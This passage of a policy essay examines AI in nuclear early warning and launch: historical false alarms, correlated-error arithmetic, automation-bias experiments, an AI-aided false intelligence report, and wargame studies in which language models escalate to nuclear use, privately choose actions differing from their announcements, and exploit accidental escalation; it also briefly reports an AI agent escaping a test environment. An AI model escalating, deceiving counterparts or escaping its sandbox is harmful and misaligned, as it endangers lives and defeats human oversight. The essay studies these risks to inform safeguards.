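On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that runs missile warning, showed a massive Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and called off the alert after about six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

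On June 3, 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching and, seconds later, many more. Bomber crews started their engines. A 46-cent chip had failed in the equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts, and it was putting 2s where there should have been zeros. The numbers kept changing, and the screens at different command posts disagreed. When Strategic Air Command called NORAD, officers there found no attack in the sensor data. The fault recurred three days later.

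The Soviet case was harder. On September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The satellite had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. Ground radars showed nothing, but real missiles would not yet have risen above their horizon. Petrov relied mainly on his beliefs that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that the new system was not yet trustworthy.

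| Date | What failed | Who caught it | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data entered the live system | Duty officers at the American command posts | Direct reports from satellites and radars |
| June 1980 | A chip in the equipment that sent out warning messages | Duty officers at Strategic Air Command and NORAD | NORAD's own sensor data; screens that disagreed |
| September 1983 | A satellite mistook sunlight for launches | Petrov | Very little, apart from the small size of the "attack" |

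In the American cases the computers failed but the sensors worked, so officers could bypass the computers and get reports directly from the sensor sites. That would be harder if an AI model processed the signals at each site, because those reports would come from the model too. Petrov reasoned that the attack on his screen was too small to be real. A model trained on simulations of full-scale attacks could produce a false alarm that looked like one, and the same reasoning might then fail.

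No national leader had to decide anything in these three cases, because people lower in the chain of command caught the errors first. The cases are therefore good evidence about the staff of warning centers but almost none about presidents. Yet a government could replace an officer in Petrov's position with software and still comply with the Lima statement.

### Why a second alarm may add little

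Officers who see an alarm look for a second one from an independent source, as the American rule of dual phenomenology requires. A short calculation shows how much depends on the word "independent". The numbers are only illustrative, since governments keep the real error rates secret and nobody knows the true chance of an attack. Suppose that:

- whenever the system checks for an attack, the chance that one is under way is 1 in 10,000;
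- each sensor detects 99.9 percent of real attacks;
- when there is no attack, each sensor gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000.

Now imagine 10 million checks. An attack is under way in 1,000 of them, and in the other 9,999,000 there is none.

1. **One alarm.** The first sensor detects 999 of the 1,000 attacks. It also gives 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,998 alarms, 999 are real, so the chance that an alarm means an attack is 999 ÷ 10,998, or about 9 percent.
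2. **Two independent alarms.** The second sensor confirms 998 of those 999 attacks. It repeats only 1 in 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms, which leaves about 10. The chance of an attack is now 998 ÷ 1,008, or about 99 percent.
3. **Two alarms processed by one AI.** Suppose the same model interprets both feeds, and half of the first feed's false alarms recur in the second because the model makes the same mistake twice. There are still 998 real double alarms, but now about 5,000 false ones. The chance of an attack is 998 ÷ 5,998, or about 17 percent.

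In both the second and third cases, the person deciding would see two sensors reporting an attack. If they trusted the rule, they would think an attack was nearly certain, but in the third case five out of six double alarms would be false.

The same result can be expressed in odds. Before any alarm, the odds of an attack are about 1 to 10,000. Each independent alarm multiplies those odds by 999, because a sensor is 999 times as likely to sound during an attack as at any other time (99.9 percent divided by 0.1 percent). If half of the false alarms recur, the second alarm multiplies the odds by only about 2 (99.9 percent divided by 50 percent).

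Even a much smaller overlap would make the second feed a weaker check on the first. If a tenth of the first feed's false alarms recurred in the second, two alarms would mean about a 50 percent chance of attack. If one in a hundred recurred, the chance would be 91 percent. Engineers would therefore have to show that shared errors were very rare, which would be difficult without data from a real attack.

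The result of this calculation also depends on how likely leaders thought an attack was before the alarms. In a severe crisis they might put the chance at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Two alarms from the shared model would then raise their estimate to 95 percent. That would be correct if the 1 in 100 estimate was sound. But if it came from faulty intelligence and the true figure was still 1 in 10,000, leaders would believe an attack was 95 percent likely when the chance was only 17 percent. AI used for ordinary intelligence work, outside early-warning systems, could therefore make a false alarm more convincing.

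### How often people accept a machine's mistakes

People tend to accept the output of automated systems without checking it enough, a habit known as automation bias. In 2003, Patriot air-defense missile systems misidentified aircraft in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to machine error, human error and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

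They also ran one of the largest experiments on the subject, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and judged whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy's. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was "still undergoing testing" or had already been tested extensively, and whether its advice was right.

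Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among those who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those with moderate knowledge, and 16 percent among those who knew most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more trusting, but further knowledge seems to make them more careful. Because the advice was sometimes right, switching was not always an error, so these figures measure influence more than bias.

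A newer study separates good advice from bad and uses people closer to the military. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

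This is encouraging for anyone who relies on trained officers. It is also the best answer to the claim that a human in the loop merely approves whatever the machine proposes, since most participants did not. But cadets in the same study changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when told that it was still in testing (4.6 percent). Trusting a tested system more is normally sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct. Any AI that a government approved for nuclear warning would also be described as extensively tested.

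A long record of success may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An early-warning system would normally be right for years, because the correct output on almost every day is that nobody is attacking, so the officers on duty would have little practice at catching its mistakes.

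People also reject correct AI advice. Cadets and members of the public both did so in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Some may simply have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a deadly case from 1988, when the crew of the American warship Vincennes, under extreme stress, dismissed a correct identification by the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

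These experiments were very different from a nuclear alert. No lives depended on the aircraft pictures, and the cadets were students who received a trivial amount of course credit. Each person worked alone, whereas warning officers work in teams with checklists. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alarm. The results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, but the researchers could not prove that training was the cause, and some cadets still followed wrong advice.

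### The ship's cargo

In the clearest recent case, a false intelligence report prepared with AI circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program through the Middle East. CNN first reported the incident on September 18, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). American forces had prepared to intercept the ship, according to four anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

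The error came to light just before the operation. Cohen said, in remarks that Chinese state television broadcast in translation, that officers looked at the intelligence again at the last moment and discovered that AI had helped produce it. According to Chen, the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the ship's cargo.

*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter summary of the CNN story, adds details but is a weaker source. According to the summary, the analyst worked at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts and concluded that the cargo was nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officers stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources reportedly said that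 the assessment "almost started a war".

That source may have been exaggerating. Boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have caused a serious crisis, but states have survived worse incidents without fighting. It is also unclear how much the software was to blame. The Straits Times' summary attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while Chen attributes it to the chatbot. Both can be true if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it.

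This case supports both sides of the argument. Human review caught the problem before anyone boarded the ship, but several people had already seen the report and acted on it, and planning had gone as far as it could short of boarding. If the newsletter's account is right, the second use of AI did as much harm as the first, because it made a guess look like a finished report that other officers would assume an analyst had checked. Those officers were still making the decisions, but they had no sign that the report deserved less trust than usual.

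The review also depended on having enough time. A ship moves slowly, so the planners could check the evidence again before the boarding party set out. A president who had to decide within minutes would not have time to find out which sentence of a briefing had come from a chatbot.

### What language models recommend in simulated crises

Besides supplying facts, an AI could advise a leader by ranking the available options. Researchers have tested how language models behave as advisers, mostly by having them play the leader.

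The study that drew attention to the subject is now mainly of historical interest. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries, who could choose actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), all five showed a statistically significant tendency to escalate at the start, and some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. In rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. Developers have since replaced all five models, and the study had no human players for comparison.

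Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison by giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 100 national security experts and to language models. The game offered no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Others say more cautiously that the study shows models can be more aggressive. The models also failed to reflect differences between the people they were supposed to represent. If that is still true, a leader who asked a model how a cautious opponent would react might get much the same answer as for a reckless one.

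Payne's own study is more elaborate and uses newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them without numbers ranking their severity.

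The models often used nuclear weapons. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical use (strikes with shorter-range weapons, short of all-out war) in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and two other cases occurred because the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

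Two of Payne's results bear directly on nuclear warning:

- **Deadlines.** In games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained and used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of them. In games with a deadline, it did so every time. A model that gave moderate advice in ordinary tests might therefore give very different advice when a leader had to choose before missiles landed. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. They were also counted in turns, not minutes.
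- **Accidents.** When the simulation made an action more severe by accident, only the side that had acted knew. The opponent saw an attack and could not tell that nobody had intended it. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. Instead of treating the accident as a reason to calm things down, the models sometimes planned to exploit the fear it had caused.

There are good reasons not to read these games as forecasts. The models were trying to win, and every game produced a winner, so restraint had little reward. Their instructions described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk. A model playing a ruthless leader in a story may also behave differently from the same model advising a real one. There were only 21 games. Most importantly, no human had to approve the model's choice before a launch, so the games left out the one safeguard the Lima statement is about.

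*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, had less alarming results. It asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the half that concerned crises, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 questions. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

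In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so their different designs explain at least part of the contrast with Payne's results. A long game gives a model more chances to cross the nuclear threshold than a single question does. Whether a model recommends nuclear weapons depends heavily on the situation the user describes, so neither study shows that it has a fixed willingness to do so.

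A leader may find the instability of the answers more worrying. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the crisis questions. Some of this variation comes from the method, because Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options and used a setting that lets answers vary. But the order of the options should not affect whether a country threatens nuclear war. Adding sentences that called the threat existential and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike made three of the models more likely to choose nuclear options. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could reflect a realistic view of a weak state's position or a stereotype from the training data, and the study does not establish which.

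Advice that changes from one run to the next would be a useful warning sign if the leader saw all five answers, but in a short briefing the leader would probably see only one.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that users could reduce the models' tendency to escalate with simple interventions, and it argues that such results should "temper expectations about the inherent danger" of language models in national security. It reasonably points out that escalation is sometimes the right policy, so a good adviser would not always recommend restraint. But a few lines of instructions could also make a model less cautious, and the leader may not know who wrote them. The paper predicts that if machines keep getting things right in conventional warfare, their recommendations will carry more weight elsewhere in government. Automation bias could then spread from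 target lists to nuclear options.

Nobody has publicly shown how experienced officials choose between nuclear options under time pressure when an AI has ranked the options, which is what most needs testing. The studies of automation bias look at people working with an AI, but on simple tasks, and the nuclear simulations mostly don't involve people.

### What AI could do for the person deciding

People also make mistakes without AI, so they are not a safe standard of comparison. The crew of the Vincennes misread the evidence, and in 1979 people let test data into a live warning system. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios to human leaders, who might also have threatened nuclear war in some of them. A fair test would compare how well the same person decides with and without AI.

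AI could do better at filtering out false alarms. A model that had learned to recognize sunlight on clouds might have spared Petrov his decision. In the calculation above, suppose AI cut each sensor's false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but half of the remaining false alarms still appeared in both feeds. The chance of a real attack would then be 50 percent after one alarm, up from 9 percent, and 67 percent after two, up from 17 percent. Two alarms would still be far less reliable than they were with two independent sensors and no AI, when the chance was 99 percent.

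Using the AI on only one feed gives the best result. If it cut that feed's false alarms to a tenth, and the other feed kept its old, separate software, alarms from both would mean a 99.9 percent chance of attack. Whether AI helps or harms therefore depends largely on whether engineers build the system so that something independent still checks it, rather than simply on whether AI is allowed.

Filtering software that rejects more false alarms may also reject a real warning. Missing a warning does less harm to a state that can still retaliate from submarines after an attack than to one that depends on missiles in silos. The state with submarines can therefore more safely use a filter that rejects doubtful warnings.

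Officers would also have to believe the filter. If they rejected correct advice as often as the cadets did, they would sometimes ignore an AI that had correctly identified a false alarm. This seems more likely in a crisis, when they would expect an attack and correct advice would matter most, than in a calm period, when they would already doubt the alarm.

AI could also give officers more time to check a warning by processing the sensor data faster. Officers needed about six minutes to dismiss the 1979 false alarm, which is nearly all the time a president might have after the first alert of a submarine attack. Saving a minute or two at the start could determine whether officers finish the check before the president has to decide.

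## What would it take to separate AI from early-warning and launch systems?

Engineers could keep AI out of the path that carries a launch order, because orders travel along a few routes that each government fully controls. They could also keep at least one warning channel free of machine learning. But they could not reliably keep AI out of everything that shapes a leader's view of an attack, because that information comes from many sources, some outside the nuclear system.

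Most proposals so far state a goal without working out the wording or the engineering. In March 2024 Alice Saltini, then research coordinator at the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, suggested a moratorium on AI in sensitive functions. A year later SIPRI called for red lines on the extent and type of AI in nuclear systems. The European Leadership Network is now working with two American groups on *Firebreaks*, a project intended to produce a "comprehensive menu of specific options".

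The table sets out five possible commitments. The sample sentences are only illustrations, and neither government has proposed them.

| Commitment | Sample sentence for a joint statement |
|---|---|
| No AI in launch orders | "Neither country will allow AI to authorize a nuclear launch or to create, alter or send a launch order, and every order will require a human decision made at the time." |
| No AI recommendation to use nuclear weapons | "Neither country will use AI to recommend the use of nuclear weapons, or to rank options that include it." |
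| No AI as the sole basis for an attack assessment | "Neither country will treat an attack as confirmed unless a warning channel without machine learning supports that judgment." |
| No AI in early warning | "Neither country will use AI in the satellites, radars and data processing that warn of missile attack." |
| No AI-enabled cyber interference | "Neither country will use AI-enabled cyber operations to enter, disrupt or deceive the other's nuclear command, control and communications." |

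The first four cover more and more of a country's own system. The fifth restricts what each country does to the other's.

### The launch order

To keep AI out of launch orders, a government would need to send them over a separate network with no data connection to any system that runs AI. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, makes the clearest proposal of this kind in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He wants any AI used in early warning to stay "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". An alarm could then lead to a launch only if a person read it, made a decision and entered an order on a different machine.

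That gap would need procedures to protect it. Two people could enter and check each order independently, much as American launch crews already act in pairs, so that no one person could pass on a machine's output. Software updates would also need controls, since they can carry new code across the gap. A workable rule would require two people to approve each update and engineers to test it on a disconnected copy of the system, and would bar changes during a crisis unless the software had failed. The nuclear powers have experience with technical barriers of this sort. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, SIPRI, 2025) points to permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code.

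This commitment would require few changes. Software already composes launch messages, but programs with fixed rules can do that job without AI. The main conflict is with cyber defense. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, but they mention that work continues on cybersecurity for NC3. A ban on all AI in the launch network would remove that protection. The sample sentence would let a monitoring program alert people to an intruder, but engineers would have to prevent the program from blocking messages itself, because it might block a genuine order.

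The words "made at the time" close a loophole in the Lima statement. Under the Lima wording, a leader could approve a response in advance, leave a machine to decide when the conditions for it had been met, and still claim that a human had made the decision.

Another loophole arises after the order is given. On ChinaTalk, former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi described a president approving a general option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region strike their targets without further approval. He said no American nuclear delivery system works this way today. Su and colleagues propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. They would probably extend it to vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that a state could not escape the ban by calling a system conventional. Chris McGuire, who worked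 on the subject at the State Department and the White House, said on the same podcast that he would probably accept such a ban for the foreseeable future. Neither country would give up much now, but the extension could restrict future drones that their armed forces want for conventional war.

Critics usually object that a rule on launch orders forbids something nobody would do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because political leaders would never surrender the decision to launch. That is probably true of presidents, but institutions can automate one step at a time without anyone proposing to hand over the whole decision. The narrow principle of human control over launch orders has wider support than it did in 2025. Kimball quotes a Russian report from May 2026 which states that human judgment plays "a decisive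 role" in the country's nuclear forces.

### Recommendations to use nuclear weapons

SIPRI (2025) warned in June that opaque recommendations from decision-support software can bias a leader toward acting. A ban on such recommendations would address this risk directly but is hard to draft. A program might report that one option would destroy 90 percent of the enemy's silos and another only 50 percent. That is not a recommendation, but most readers would see which option came out ahead. The sample sentence therefore also forbids ranking. It applies to any list that includes nuclear use, because if software could recommend every option except a nuclear one, a leader might treat the lack of a recommendation as a hint.

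Kimball would go further and bar AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans, or for changes to those plans during a war. That would affect planners in peacetime as well as the president's briefing. Vaddi gives the best argument against so wide a rule. In a nuclear war, staff would struggle to track which targets still existed, and AI could identify those already destroyed. A president with that information might use fewer nuclear weapons. But software can report damage without ranking the remaining options, so a ban on ranking would preserve most of this benefit.

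A separate network would not be enough to enforce the rule, because an AI's recommendation can arrive as an ordinary paragraph in a report. Staff would need labels showing which parts of a briefing came from AI, and those labels would have to stay in every summary on the way to the president. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, supports a similar measure. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin adds that leaders must be able to challenge an AI's assumptions and have time to disregard its conclusions.

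Software could attach such labels automatically to anything an official system produced, but not to a sentence that an analyst had retyped or a conclusion that an adviser remembered from a chatbot. The false report about the Chinese ship's cargo in spring 2026 apparently lost its origins in much the same way.

The commitment would also interfere with American plans. Kimball quotes Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large volumes of data. Correll could keep using AI for that analysis, but he would have to give up any tool that ranked nuclear options by merit, and his staff would have to prepare the president's one-page summary of the options without AI.

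### A warning channel without machine learning

The third commitment allows AI in early-warning systems but doesn't let it confirm an attack alone. One complete channel, from the sensor to the officer's screen, would run on conventional software with its own communication line and display, while AI could process another. In the illustrative calculation of alarms, a double alarm was far more trustworthy under this arrangement than when one model processed both feeds. To get that benefit, engineers would have to look for hidden links between the channels. For example, if an AI had already filtered the raw data that both channels used, neither would be an independent check on the other.

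US warning officers already need confirmation from two kinds of sensor, so this would add one condition to an existing rule. Adjusting the use of systems that merge data would be harder. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, NORAD uses a tool called Pathfinder to combine more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. NORAD could keep Pathfinder, but its officers could not treat the merged picture as independent confirmation of an alarm from a sensor that had fed into it.

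China might find the commitment harder to carry out. It is building both satellites and radars, so it could run two separate channels. But it has less old software to fall back on, and if its new systems rely on machine learning throughout, it would have to build a conventional channel.

Rules for updates matter even more here than in the launch network. Engineers who retrain a model to correct one mistake can introduce another, and they may not find it until an unusual event occurs. They could reduce that danger in several ways:

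- They could freeze the model while it is in service, so that it does not keep learning from live data.
- They could run each new version beside the old one for months before connecting it to an alarm.
- They could update the two channels at different times, with different teams, so that one mistake does not reach both.

Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism, modeled on major AI companies' promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul to halt systems whose risks became intolerable. In a warning center, a shutdown switch is useful only if officers can still see incoming missiles after they press it, which the conventional channel would make possible.

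The two channels will sometimes conflict. If the AI reported an attack and the conventional channel showed nothing, officers would treat the attack as unconfirmed and keep checking. That would be the right response to a false alarm, but the wrong one if the attacker had used stealthy missiles that only the AI could detect. Su and colleagues observe that the fear of missing such a strike gives governments a reason to adopt more AI.

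Some Chinese writing supports the reasoning behind a conventional channel, though not the remedy itself. According to Su and colleagues, Lu Chuanying, formerly of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, argues that people would doubt AI-enabled nuclear control systems in an emergency because the systems lack transparency. Officers could answer that doubt if they could explain how one of their two channels worked.

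### AI anywhere in early warning

A complete ban on AI in early warning faces more serious objections. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to help greatly with warning and detection, and would apply the ban only to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

One difficulty is that these systems already contain AI. The Institute for Security and Technology counts the fixed-rule software that recognizes a missile launch as a kind of AI, and under that definition the sample sentence would require both countries to switch off their warning systems. A ban on machine learning alone would avoid that result, but each government would still have to find and replace learned components in its sensor processing, including those supplied by contractors. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that a "staggering" number of other networks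 and sensors do or could connect to them. SIPRI (2026) reports that AI already enhances China's command, intelligence and surveillance functions, so China would face a similar search.

The other objection is that a ban could make warning slower or less accurate. As satellites multiply, older software may miss launches or take longer to sort real ones from noise, and a leader with less time might act on weaker evidence. The concern also applies to China. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile forces, claimed in 2020 that China could respond "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed, according to Su and colleagues. Slower warning would leave forces that operated this way even less time to respond. A European Leadership Network survey of Chinese writing (2023) found that some authors expect AI to make early warning faster and more accurate, while others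 stress the risks.

Supporters of a ban reply that warning systems worked for decades without modern machine learning, so a ban would not leave either country unable to detect an attack. They also argue that governments can gain time by other means. Gryazin recommends de-alerting, which means making weapons take longer to launch, so that leaders feel less pressure to act on a warning. China already does this to some extent by storing most of its warheads apart from its missiles.

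The second reply is sound in principle, but it depends on a change in posture that the United States has long resisted. A government that gave up better warning but kept its silo missiles ready to launch would be worse off than it is now. A complete ban would also give up AI's ability to filter out false alarms, and would add little safety beyond what a protected conventional channel provides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* is more practical. It assumes that AI will enter warning sensors and recommends that the Pentagon manage the hazards, such as automation bias and software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

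### Cyber operations against the other side

Su and colleagues warn that AI can strengthen cyberattacks on nuclear command systems before a launch. They also summarize a dialogue in which Chinese and American experts identified several ways cyber operations could upset nuclear stability. One government might spy on the other's nuclear networks. It might attack a network that serves both civilian and military users without intending any nuclear effect. A third party might also attack to start a conflict between the two governments.

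A promise not to interfere would require controls on the attacker's software more than on the nuclear system. A government could program its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to avoid listed networks. It could also record what the agents do and require a person's approval before they enter any foreign military system. But neither government will give the other a full list of its nuclear networks, and an agent may discover what a system does only after breaking into it. Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces make such mistakes more likely.

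Governments may also be unable to guarantee how their AI agents behave. Gryazin cites a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. He concludes that assurances about a model's behavior are not enough and that AI tools need several layers of barriers, though he does not think the case proves that AI could break into nuclear command.

The phrase "AI-enabled" weakens the sample sentence, because the victim of an intrusion may be unable to tell whether AI took part, and an attack by human hackers would be just as alarming. A better text would cover all cyber interference, but that would restrict intelligence gathering, which neither government is likely to give up. A narrower promise could forbid disruption and deception while tolerating espionage, but an intruder who can read a system can often alter it too, and the victim would not know which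 the intruder intended.

Rules of conduct have worked as a model before. Su and colleagues cite two US–Soviet agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. Both regulated risky behavior instead of banning weapons, and the 1989 agreement covered harmful interference with command-and-control networks. It applied to peacetime contacts between the two armed forces, so it offers little guidance on what either side would do in a war.

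### Limits by type of software

Governments could also limit which kinds of AI they use, rather than where they use it. The most promising version would bar language models and autonomous agents from early warning, attack assessment and launch, but allow older signal-processing software and models that do one task.

This division has a technical basis. Fixed-rule software always gives the same output for the same input, and the Institute for Security and Technology says nuclear planners have traditionally preferred systems that are predictable and open to checking. A narrow model trained to recognize missile plumes is harder to explain, but it has a limited set of outputs, and engineers can test it against recorded missile launches. A language model can produce almost any text, and small changes in the question can alter its answer. An agent can also take actions. The European Leadership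 Network's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) reports significant concerns about whether large models are reliable enough for critical functions. Shanahan thinks it will be much harder to enforce limits on advanced agents than to direct them toward particular tasks.

In 2025 Shanahan also judged language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for nuclear intelligence work. Models have improved a lot since then, so the case for a limit should depend on how well anyone can test them for an event that has never happened, rather than on how often they make mistakes. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer by that measure, because it can do more things that nobody thought to test.

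The limit would require little change now, since neither country is known to rely on language models or agents for warning or launch. But it would conflict with the Pentagon's wider push to adopt commercial models quickly, and perhaps with the use of agents to defend nuclear networks against intruders.

Limiting AI by type has two technical weaknesses. Engineers can use the same basic design for a language model and for a program that analyzes radar signals, so a rule would have to describe what a system does as well as how it is built. A narrow model can also still mistake sunlight for a missile. A limit by type would therefore work best alongside the conventional warning channel.

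### The argument for an automatic response

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin reach almost the opposite conclusion. They argue that faster and stealthier weapons are leaving American leaders too little time to respond. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive in the 1950s, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch, according to an engineer they quote. An enemy who believed the president could not respond in time might be tempted to strike first.

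*America Needs a Dead Hand* considers three conventional remedies and a fourth based on AI. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike and retaliate later. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place its own weapons close enough to frighten its rivals into arms control. Under the fourth option, the president would choose responses in advance, and an AI system would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. According to the paper, this would go well beyond the Soviet Perimeter system, because the machine would act on "its own assessment of the inbound threat".

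News coverage made the proposal sound more definite than it was. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described it as giving AI control over the launch button. This fairly describes the fourth option, but Lowther and McGiffin wrote only that such a system "may be necessary", and that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond rather than which remedy Washington chose. They also conceded that AI is "no panacea" and that it could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as a program learns Go.

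Their concern about time is reasonable, and Correll has since expressed a similar one. The remedy doesn't solve it, for several reasons:

- **Detection.** The weapons they fear most are dangerous because sensors have trouble seeing them. A machine that decides faster cannot respond to a missile that nobody has detected, and if engineers make the sensors more sensitive, they will probably get more false alarms.
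- **False alarms.** Perimeter was supposed to wait for nuclear explosions, but the American system would act on a warning alone. It would launch on any false alarm that its sensors and software failed to catch.
- **Protection.** Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting to retaliate means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But a faster launch would not stop missiles that were already in the air.
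- **Alternatives.** The United States already has submarines that can retaliate after an attack. It could also strengthen communications and the arrangements for passing command to surviving leaders, both of which would keep a person in charge.

Officials and experts have shown little enthusiasm for the idea. O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". Su and colleagues report that in December 2024 the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though Russia is believed to have kept Perimeter.

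An automatic response still has some deterrent value against an enemy that believes it can kill the whole leadership and cut every link to the submarines. That would be very hard to do, and the risk of a false alarm would exist every day, whether or not anyone attempted such an attack.

### What engineers can and cannot separate

A launch order is easier to isolate than information about an attack. The order has a known format, a few authorized senders and a fixed set of receivers, so engineers can build a network that accepts nothing else. Information about an attack has no fixed format or set of sources, because people are supposed to gather it from wherever they can.

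Separation is therefore technically possible for the first commitment and for a ban on autonomous nuclear delivery systems. It is only partly possible for the second, because a government can remove software that ranks nuclear options but not every AI-written judgment from the advice a leader hears. It is possible for the third if each government pays for a conventional warning channel and protects it from shared data and updates. A complete ban on AI in early warning is possible for a newly built, isolated system but not realistic for the networks that either country now operates. The promise on cyber interference depends on restraint, and no design can guarantee it while each side hides its nuclear networks from the other.

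Each government could begin alone by finding out where its own systems already use AI. National "fail-safe" reviews look for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by accident or without authority, and Su and colleagues want them to examine AI failures as well. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement with four other groups, points out that such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification. Its signatories include former American commanders and two Chinese experts, Ren Libo of the Grandview Institution, which co-issued the statement, and Shen Dingli, formerly of Fudan University. The idea therefore has some support among Chinese specialists, though no government signed the statement.

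## Could the two governments agree on what the words mean?

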